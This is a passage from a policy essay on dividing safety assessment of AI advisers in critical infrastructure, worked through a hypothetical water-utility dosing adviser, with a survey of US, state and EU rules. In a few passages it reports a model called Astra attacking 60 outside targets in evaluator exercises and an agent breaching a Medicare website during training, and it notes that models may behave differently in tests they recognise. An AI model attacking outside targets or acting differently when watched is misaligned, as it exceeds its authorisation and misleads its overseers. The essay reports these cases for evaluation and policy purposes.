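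A sector regulator with its own inspectors might do better, since it can visit plants and demand records. It would still need error rates from the developer or the integrator.

### What stops the parties from sharing

GAO didn't disclose which sector produced which assessment, because the information might be sensitive. A water utility therefore can't tell from the audit whether its sector's assessment was the one that included an estimate of likelihood. Utilities also don't tell developers how their plants work, because that information might be sensitive too.

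Much of this secrecy is unnecessary for a joint estimate. In the earlier calculation with failed sensors, the integrator had error rates for three conditions, and the operator knew how many answers a year fell into each. The operator could send the integrator those three counts without revealing how anyone might override the pump. It could also get the error rates from the integrator and do the multiplication itself, without sharing the counts. Either way, the operator would not have to disclose how often the night shift catches mistakes, which would be useful to an attacker.

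Developers also keep secrets. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI scored zero for disclosing information about their models, such as size and components, according to Stanford CRFM. A company may have good reasons to protect these facts from competitors, but the utility doesn't need them. It needs to know how often the model invents a reading, which reveals very little about how the company built the model. A developer may want to hide this rate because it is unflattering, which is a much weaker reason for secrecy.

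A better argument for keeping test questions private is that if a developer trains its next model on them, a good score may only show that the model has seen them before. Utilities therefore want the developer to publish its results and enough about its methods to interpret them, but not necessarily every question.

Resellers separate the developer from the utility, a more mundane problem that may do more damage. The developer's contract is usually with the integrator, which may sell through a distributor, so the utility might not know which model its adviser uses. Warnings from the developer and complaints from the control room then have to pass through both companies. If each company takes two weeks to forward a warning, the utility hears about it a month late. An integrator could fix most of this by displaying the model's version and settings in the product and promising in its contract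 to forward warnings within a day.

### Pooled tests and independent assessors

Sharing existing information isn't enough if nobody has tested the model on dosing. Utilities could build a common test by contributing old control-room records to a trade association or regulator, which would remove anything that identified a plant. A laboratory would then run each new version of an adviser on all the records and report its error rate in each condition.

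The main advantage is in rare conditions. To estimate an error rate p to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, a tester needs about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/d²

answers. The table applies this to the invented error rates from the failed-sensor example, with ten answers a day at each plant.

| Condition | Error rate and margin | Answers needed | Time at one plant | Time at 100 plants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
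| Everything working | 0.1% ± 0.05 points | about 15,400 | 4 years | 16 days |
| A sensor has failed | 20% ± 2 points | about 1,540 | 31 years | 16 weeks |
| The source water has just changed | 25% ± 2 points | about 1,800 | 90 years | 11 months |

No single utility could measure its AI adviser's errors after a change of source water, because the developer would replace the model dozens of times before the utility had collected enough records. A hundred utilities together could collect enough in a year, and could then test the next version in a day or two. The records stay useful as long as the plants stay roughly the same.

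The formula holds only if the answers are independent, but ten answers during one sensor failure may all be wrong for the same reason. The pool would then need records from many separate failures, and collecting them would take longer than the table suggests. Plants also differ, so the laboratory should report results by type of plant. An average error rate of 20% could conceal a rate of 5% at plants with modern sensors and 60% at plants with old ones. Somebody also has to pay engineers to decide the right dose for each old record, which would probably be the most tedious part of the job.

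The test questions might also leak, because the laboratory has to send all of them to the developer if the model runs on the developer's computers. The contract could forbid the developer from training on the questions, and the laboratory could add new records each year and check whether the model does suspiciously better on the old ones.

Independent assessors can also find failures that a developer's own tests miss. OpenAI planted two tempting targets in the computer systems around a set of very hard hacking exercises, and Astra attacked neither. In the UK institute's exercises, which offered a different temptation, Astra made the 60 attacks on outside targets. The institute's results didn't refute OpenAI's, because OpenAI had cautioned that its test covered only two targets in an unusual setting. But anyone who had read only OpenAI's results would have underestimated the model's tendency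 to attack outside targets.

Assessors need time and access to be useful. Apollo had three days with Astra and could see its written reasoning for only two of them. It compared Astra with an older model rather than Sol because it had never had access to Sol's reasoning. Scripps News reports that in September Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators see roughly as much of its internal systems as its own risk staff can. This would help a great deal with assessing the model but not the pump, and the experts a frontier developer invites are unlikely to have worked in a water plant.

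The utility may therefore need both an outside laboratory that can test the adviser on pooled records and a local engineer from outside the utility who can watch a drill. For a small utility, the engineer could come from a larger one nearby. Neither has to be a permanent official, but a regulator would have to check that both were competent and that the integrator hadn't picked them for leniency.

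### Facts that nobody has yet

Disclosure can supply a missing fact only if someone already knows it. A developer has its customers' complaints, an integrator knows which version of the model is in the product, and an operator knows how often its sensors fail. Sometimes the fact is in a company's records but no one there has noticed it, as with the Medicare breach, which OpenAI took nearly eight weeks to find. In such cases, a duty to disclose helps outsiders only if someone also has a duty to look for the problem.

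Other facts can only be learned through testing. Someone has to test an adviser on a few thousand examples to learn how often it overlooks a double-strength delivery, and run a drill to learn how often the night shift approves a wrong dose. A rule that required only disclosure might discourage this testing, since a company could avoid publishing embarrassing results by not running the tests.

Nobody can measure how the next version of a model will behave before it exists, or how the present one will behave in a flood unlike any on record. Nobody yet knows how far a model's good behaviour in tests it recognises as tests will carry over to ordinary use. Officials at the federal cybersecurity agency told GAO that historical data on AI in infrastructure was limited and might remain so, so any estimate of accident rates across a sector is little better than a guess. Reports of near misses would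 slowly improve these estimates, provided that utilities also reported how many suggestions their AI advisers had made.

In the meantime, operators can prefer arrangements that are safe whatever the answers turn out to be. The water utility's pump limit is one example. A hospital has nothing as simple, but it could use a model only to suggest that a nurse reassess a patient. Patients the model overlooks would then keep the place in the queue the nurse had already assigned them.

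## How law and official guidance divide the duty, and what they leave unassigned

American officials have published a lot of advice on using AI in infrastructure, but nearly all of it is voluntary. Several states have passed binding laws for frontier developers, though these deal with much larger disasters than a wrong dose of chlorine in a water supply. *Load-Bearing*, a December 2026 paper by Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that few guardrails have emerged for the most acute risks of AI. It compares the present with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet. Those utilities have struggled with cyber threats ever since.

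### The Homeland Security framework

In November 2024 the US Department of Homeland Security released a framework that divides responsibility for AI in infrastructure among five groups: cloud and computing providers, AI developers, infrastructure owners and operators, civil society, and public bodies. HSDL's *Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure* describes these responsibilities as voluntary.

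According to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the department asks developers to test their models for biases, failure modes and vulnerabilities, and to support independent assessments of models that pose heightened risks to infrastructure. It asks operators to protect their AI systems with strong cybersecurity and to give the public meaningful information about how they use AI to provide services.

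This is close to a layered assessment. The developer's share is also broader than the weapons and hacking tests in its own safety framework, since "failure modes" could include a model inventing a sensor reading. But integrators are not a separate group, so the company that builds the dosing adviser would presumably count as an AI developer, along with the company that trained the model.

The framework has lost most of its official support. Federal News Network's *DHS unveils ‘practical’ AI responsibilities for critical infrastructure* reports that Alejandro Mayorkas, then the Homeland Security secretary, predicted it would endure because all 23 members of the department's AI Safety and Security Board supported it. He expected them to adopt its practices and persuade other organisations to do so. President Trump revoked the underlying executive order in January 2025. DHS's *Notice of Termination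 of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025) records that the department abolished the board in March. The same notice ended the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, through which officials and infrastructure companies had worked together. Hogan Lovells' *CISA reevaluating its critical infrastructure public-private partnership* reports that officials hoped to continue that cooperation under another name.

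The framework may still be available. *Partner AI Publications*, a web page of the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, still listed it in March 2025. Operators can follow it, but nobody has to, and the board that was supposed to spread it no longer exists.

### Guidance for plants that add AI

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which is also voluntary, is the most detailed official account of the operator's work. CISA wrote it with eight other agencies, including the cybersecurity authorities of Australia, Britain, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand.

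CISA wants an operator to ask first whether it needs AI or whether an established tool would do. If the operator goes ahead with AI, it should test the system in stages. The dosing adviser might start by answering questions about a simulated plant, where quick, rough tests can expose obvious faults. It could then read data from a spare controller connected to a real pump. The utility should try it in the working control room only after enough of this testing.

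The operator should also know the conditions in which the AI fails, and how many false alarms it raises relative to the number of real problems. Suppose the integrator adds an alarm that sounds for 90% of wrong doses and 5% of right ones. Of the adviser's 3,650 suggestions a year, about 18 are wrong. The alarm would sound about 16 times for a real mistake and 182 times for a correct dose, so only one alarm in 12 would signal a real mistake. CISA warns that false alarms distract staff and can lead them to make further errors.

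Another recommendation is to set thresholds for going back to a system without AI. The utility calculated earlier that, with the pump limit in place, it could tolerate one wrong suggestion in 73, or about four a month. It might therefore decide to return to manual dosing after any month with five or more. If mistakes occur independently, an adviser that is wrong once in 200 suggestions would trigger this rule by chance about once every four and a half years. An adviser with twice the tolerable error rate would trigger it in about nine months out of ten. The utility can apply the rule without knowing anything about the model, as long as someone marks every suggestion right or wrong.

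CISA is much more sceptical about language models than about other AI. It says they "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions for operational technology, because they are unreliable and can invent plausible information. CISA uses the Purdue Model, which arranges a plant's equipment in levels, from sensors and pumps at level 0 to office networks at levels 4 and 5. Language models usually work at the top two levels, while narrower predictive models work lower down. The dosing adviser would bring a language model down to level 3, where software supports the people running the plant.

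It is debatable whether the adviser makes a safety decision, since each dose needs staff approval. But if staff approve nearly everything it recommends, they may be leaving the decision to the adviser, and CISA doesn't say when advice becomes a decision. CISA does want a person involved whenever AI actively controls equipment, because a problem can get worse before anyone notices it.

CISA's worked example is weaker than its general advice. In it, a fictional company considers an AI system meant to predict generator failures 30 days in advance. The example sets targets of 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs but lists only one risk, that staff may replace equipment too early. It omits the possibility that the AI misses a failing generator, which would often be worse. It also calls for "reliable" detection without giving a maximum rate of missed failures. A utility that copied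 this format for the dosing adviser might measure the savings on chlorine but not record what happens when the dose is too low.

CISA's advice on suppliers is more useful. It says operators should negotiate contracts that require vendors to explain the AI features in their products, supply an inventory of the software (a "software bill of materials") and disclose where the AI models run. Vendors should tell customers if they find signs that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. Operators should control when AI features are on and decide whether vendors may train models on plant data.

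Under these terms, an integrator that discovered its adviser was ignoring double-strength deliveries would have to warn the utility, but one that had never tested for the problem would have nothing to disclose. CISA's list also does not include advance notice that a developer is replacing the model. An inventory would identify the model in the product at purchase, but not necessarily the one running on the developer's computers a year later. CISA instead recommends monitoring that can detect model changes affecting safety or performance, so the utility could learn of a replacement only after the adviser had started behaving differently.

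CISA also writes that humans are ultimately responsible for safety, but this applies to the people at every company in the supply chain. The agency leaves owners and operators to agree with their suppliers on who does what.

### NIST's planned profile

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that writes technical standards, is planning guidance that would start with operators' needs. The guidance would be a profile, which adapts NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a general method for managing AI risks, to one area. *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, April 2026) proposes that the profile first guide operators towards suitable practices, then help them communicate their requirements "in an actionable way" to developers and others in the supply chain.

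The developer decides what a system card measures, and the utility then tries to work out whether any of it is relevant. Under the profile, the utility might start by writing a requirement, such as that the adviser must refuse to suggest a dose when a reading is more than five minutes old. The integrator would test the product against that requirement and ask the developer for any facts it needed about the model. A small utility might not know which requirements to write, so a tested set of examples could be the most useful part of the profile.

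Some of the requirements that Sheh and Stanley mention would be hard for a language model to meet, such as deterministic behaviour, which means that the same inputs always produce the same output. CISA notes that engineers usually build some randomness into language models, so the same question can get different answers. Sheh and Stanley's example of plant monitoring systems suits the dosing adviser better. These systems watch for changes that take the plant outside the conditions in which the AI has been verified. A similar monitor could stop the adviser when a sensor failed or the source water changed, the conditions that produced most of the wrong answers in the earlier calculation.

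NIST appears not to have published a draft of the profile by early December 2026. Its *Concept Note* web page invites companies and researchers to join a mailing list and contribute ideas. The agency is also revising the framework that the profile will adapt, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*. A utility buying an adviser this winter will have to write its own requirements.

### State laws for frontier developers

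California, New York and Illinois have passed binding laws for companies that develop frontier models. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, as Mondaq reported in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, and most of it also takes effect on January 1, 2027.

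Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that SB 315 largely follows the other two laws. Developers must publish a framework for managing risk, issue transparency reports, report critical safety incidents and register with the state. Illinois is also the first state to require an independent audit, which a frontier developer must commission annually if its revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

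These laws give some legal force to commitments that developers had mostly made voluntarily. But they cover only "catastrophic risk", which the Illinois General Assembly defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. This threshold is much lower than the one in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. A badly overdosed water supply could seriously injure more than 50 people, so such an accident could be large enough to qualify.

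However, the incident must also involve the model doing one of the things the statute lists. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* says all three laws focus narrowly on the most severe harms, including help with weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks. An honest mistake about chlorine would probably not count, even if it put everyone on a street in hospital.

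The Illinois audits, which begin in 2028, won't fill this gap. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with its obligations, not whether its model is good at dosing. The law also doesn't cover a typical integrator, because integrators don't typically train frontier models. Only the state's attorney general can enforce SB 315, so a utility that found a mistake in a transparency report couldn't sue under it. MultiState says the same of the California and New York laws.

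The statutes are more useful for risks that arise inside the developer. The Illinois definition covers a company's development, storage and use of a model as well as its deployment, so a developer can't limit its assessment to the products it sells. The definition also covers training runs like the one in which an agent broke into the Australian Medicare website. That breach was far below the threshold for catastrophic risk, but a more harmful one might reach it.

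Congress may eventually replace these laws. Shumaker's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* describes the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced on July 23, 2026, that would create a uniform national standard with independent audits and require developers to report critical incidents within 24 hours. The question seems to have remained open in December. Keith's *AI Cybersecurity Risks Put Pressure on Next Congress to Establish Safeguards* (2026) reports on a panel where experts from Comcast, OpenAI, Reflection AI and the Center for Democracy and Technology urged more cooperation between AI developers and infrastructure providers. If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

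### Montana's duty on deployers

Montana's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) puts a duty on the deployer, the organisation that uses the AI, which would be the water utility here. When a "critical artificial intelligence system" controls all or part of a critical infrastructure facility, the deployer must write a reasonable risk management policy that considers a recognised standard, such as NIST's framework. A plan the utility has already written under federal requirements is enough.

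The act requires very little of operators, although the policy it describes sounds like an assessment by them. The deployer has to write the policy "after deploying the system", with no deadline. CISA's staged tests come before the AI reaches the working plant, whereas a Montana utility could connect its adviser in January and start on the policy in the summer. The act doesn't require the utility to estimate the likelihood of an accident, send the policy to a regulator or revise it when the model changes. It also sets no penalty for a utility that writes nothing.

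Montana's act may not cover the dosing adviser. It treats an AI system as critical only if the system makes a "consequential decision" or is a substantial factor in one, and it never defines that term. It also exempts technology that communicates in natural language to give people information or recommendations, as long as an acceptable use policy prohibits unlawful content. A chatbot that recommends chlorine doses seems to fit this description. The exemption covers many language models, even though CISA singled out language models as especially unsuitable for safety decisions.

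If the integrator connected the adviser directly to the pump, the exemption would be harder to claim because the product would do more than inform people. The utility would have to decide whether setting a dose is a consequential decision. It probably is in ordinary English, but a court would have to decide without a definition of the term.

The bill originally had a stronger requirement. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* reports that deployers would have needed a way to disable the AI's control and return the facility to human control within a reasonable time. Legislators removed this before Governor Greg Gianforte signed the act on April 16, 2025, a date given in Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025). Being able to disable the AI reduces risk without assessing it, but a utility that had to prove it could do so would at least have tested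 whether the night shift could still dose by hand.

Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025) places the deployer's duty in a chapter on state actions that affect private property. It is part of an act meant mainly to protect people's freedom to use computers. The act lets state and local governments restrict lawful private computing only when the restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The listed interests include making infrastructure facilities adopt risk policies. A state agency that demanded tests before deployment might have to defend the demand in court.

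### The European Union

The EU's AI Act distinguishes between a provider, which puts an AI system on the market under its own name, and a deployer, which uses it. Morrison Foerster notes that the act treats AI used as a safety component in running critical infrastructure as high-risk. Lawyers could dispute whether the dosing adviser qualifies. If it does, the integrator, as provider, must identify foreseeable risks, reduce them, and give the utility instructions that state the product's accuracy and known limits. The utility must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the adviser, and report serious problems. The frontier developer must give the integrator documentation on what its model can and can't do. Article 27 requires many deployers that provide public services to assess effects on fundamental rights, but it exempts this infrastructure category. The act therefore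 gives most of the formal assessment to the integrator, which may never have visited the plant. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed these high-risk duties to December 2, 2027.

The revised EU Product Liability Directive covers compensation for injuries. Member states had until December 9, 2026 to write it into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. It counts software as a product and lets an injured person claim from the maker of a defective component as well as the maker of the finished product. A component maker has a defence if the defect came from the product's design or from the product manufacturer's instructions. A frontier developer might therefore have to pay if its model produced a made-up reading, but probably not if the integrator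 had entered the wrong chlorine strength. This gives the developer a reason to test its model and keep records, but does not require it to study an operator's pumps.

### Who would have to assess the dosing adviser

The table shows who would do four parts of the assessment under each instrument. It leaves out the Product Liability Directive, which assigns none of them.

| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | Identify hazards at the plant | Supply data on failures | Reassess after an update | Check that the parts fit together |
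|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DHS framework | Voluntary; its board abolished | Operator, in general terms | Developer tests for failure modes | Shared monitoring | No single party |
| CISA guidance | Voluntary | Operator | Vendor, if the operator negotiates for it | Operator, if it notices the change | Operator, by testing in stages |
| NIST profile | Apparently no draft | Operator states its requirements | Developer and vendor respond | Undecided | Undecided |
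| California, New York and Illinois laws | Binding in California; the other two start in January 2027 | Nobody | Developer, for catastrophic risks | Developer, for catastrophic risks | Nobody |
| Montana act | Binding, but probably exempts the adviser | Deployer, in a policy it may write later | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
| EU AI Act | High-risk duties start in December 2027 | Integrator, for foreseeable uses of the product | Developer to integrator, integrator to utility | Integrator | Nobody, for the particular plant |

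The operator has the best-defined job, but only in voluntary guidance. The American utility would identify most of the hazards and test the adviser with its own equipment if it followed CISA's guidance closely. But none of the AI laws in the table would clearly stop it from switching the adviser on if it ignored that guidance.

Older laws still apply when a utility uses AI. America's Water Infrastructure Act of 2018 requires water systems serving more than 3,300 people to assess their risks and resilience, including those of their computers and automated systems, and to review the assessment at least every five years. A careful utility would include its AI adviser. But about four in five community systems are too small to be covered, and a developer that replaced its model every six months could do so ten times between reviews. Utilities must also meet limits on chlorine in drinking water.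 They can be penalised for a breach, but the limits don't require anyone to find out how often the adviser might cause one.

None of the American laws or guidance requires anyone to give the utility an error rate for dosing. A developer can satisfy the state laws with test results on weapons and cyberattacks, and the integrator has no binding duty to test what the developer left out. The utility can't calculate the error rate from its own records, as the calculations for rare sensor failures showed.

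Nobody has a binding duty to tell the utility that the model has changed, either. Posting a new transparency report on a developer's website doesn't alert a particular plant, especially if the utility doesn't know which model its product uses. REACH requires chemical suppliers to send revised data sheets to recent customers, but the American AI laws have no equivalent requirement.

CISA's guidance comes closest to assigning someone to check that the parts fit together. Staged tests with real hardware might reveal that a small screen cuts off the adviser's warnings, but nobody has to compare the written assumptions. The integrator's manual might assume that a qualified person approves each dose, while the utility's roster has no qualified person on Sunday nights, and each document could still satisfy the people who wrote it. The EU will require the integrator to write such instructions and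 the utility to follow them, but it won't require anyone independent to check the roster.

### Contracts and procurement

A utility can refuse to buy the adviser until the integrator agrees to do these steps, without waiting for legislators to assign them. The companies have to sign a contract anyway, and it can include terms about chlorine that would be too specific for a statute. They can also change the terms faster than a state can amend a law. CISA's list of demands is a good start, and a utility could add the missing steps.

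| Missing step | What the contract could require | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Data on dosing errors | The integrator runs an agreed set of questions, some with missing or stale readings, and reports the results | The questions may leave out conditions at this plant |
| Notice of an update | The integrator gives four weeks' notice and keeps the old version running during the utility's trial | The developer may withdraw the old version sooner |
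| Warnings about failures | The integrator forwards any warning within a day | The developer may not warn the integrator |
| A check that the parts fit | Both companies sign a list of assumptions and run a drill before the adviser goes live | Both want the project to finish on time |

Large buyers can make voluntary guidance mandatory for their suppliers. Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* points out that federal contractors now have to implement NIST's catalogue of security controls, and that some procurements require its guidance on supply chains. If NIST finishes the infrastructure profile, a state could require utilities to use it in every tender for AI. Suppliers would then have to meet its requirements to sell AI to those utilities, even if no legislature had agreed on what counts as a catastrophic risk.

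This approach is weaker for the many utilities that aren't large buyers. Suppose a village utility pays $20,000 a year for its adviser, and testing each update on dosing costs the integrator $100,000. The integrator would rather lose the customer. If 200 utilities bought the adviser together, the tests would cost $500 per utility for each update, and the group would pay the integrator $4 million a year. Joint purchasing therefore makes some clauses affordable that no small utility could get alone, and one good lawyer could write them for the whole group.

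Even a large group would usually be negotiating with a company that can't keep some of these promises by itself. The utility's contract is with the integrator, which buys access to the model on the developer's terms. The integrator can guarantee four weeks' notice of an update only if the developer gives it at least that much. Otherwise, an update may end the utility's trial early and leave it with a small refund. The integrator would need matching promises from the developer, but it may itself be a small customer with little influence.

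AI can also enter a utility's operations without anyone deciding to buy it for that purpose. CISA notes that industrial devices increasingly come with AI built in, so a routine controller replacement could introduce a model that nobody at the utility chose. A software update might add one to equipment the utility already owns. A technician might also check a dosing calculation with a general office assistant that the purchasing department approved for writing letters. The utility would therefore need a rule about new uses as well as new products.

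A contract also can't make the parties look for a problem that both would prefer not to find. The utility's managers may want the savings and the integrator wants the sale, so they could sign the list of assumptions without checking it. The people who drink the water aren't parties to the contract and may never see it. If the adviser failed a test at one plant, a confidentiality clause could prevent the utility from warning the next plant.

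A regulator could get round several of these limits by making a few contract clauses compulsory for any AI that advises on or controls treatment. Integrators selling to water utilities would have to offer update notices and dosing tests to all of them, including the village with $20,000 to spend. They would then have a reason to choose developers that gave them the necessary notice. The regulator could also require utilities to report failed tests, and could inspect whether anyone had checked the assumptions. The duty would then come from regulation, and the contract would mainly be a convenient way to carry it out.

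Pendleton and colleagues argue that measures like these will become more expensive once AI is established in infrastructure. The same is true of a single purchase. A utility that signs a five-year contract now without a right to be notified of updates will have little influence over the integrator until 2031. By then, the staff who can run the plant without the adviser may have retired.
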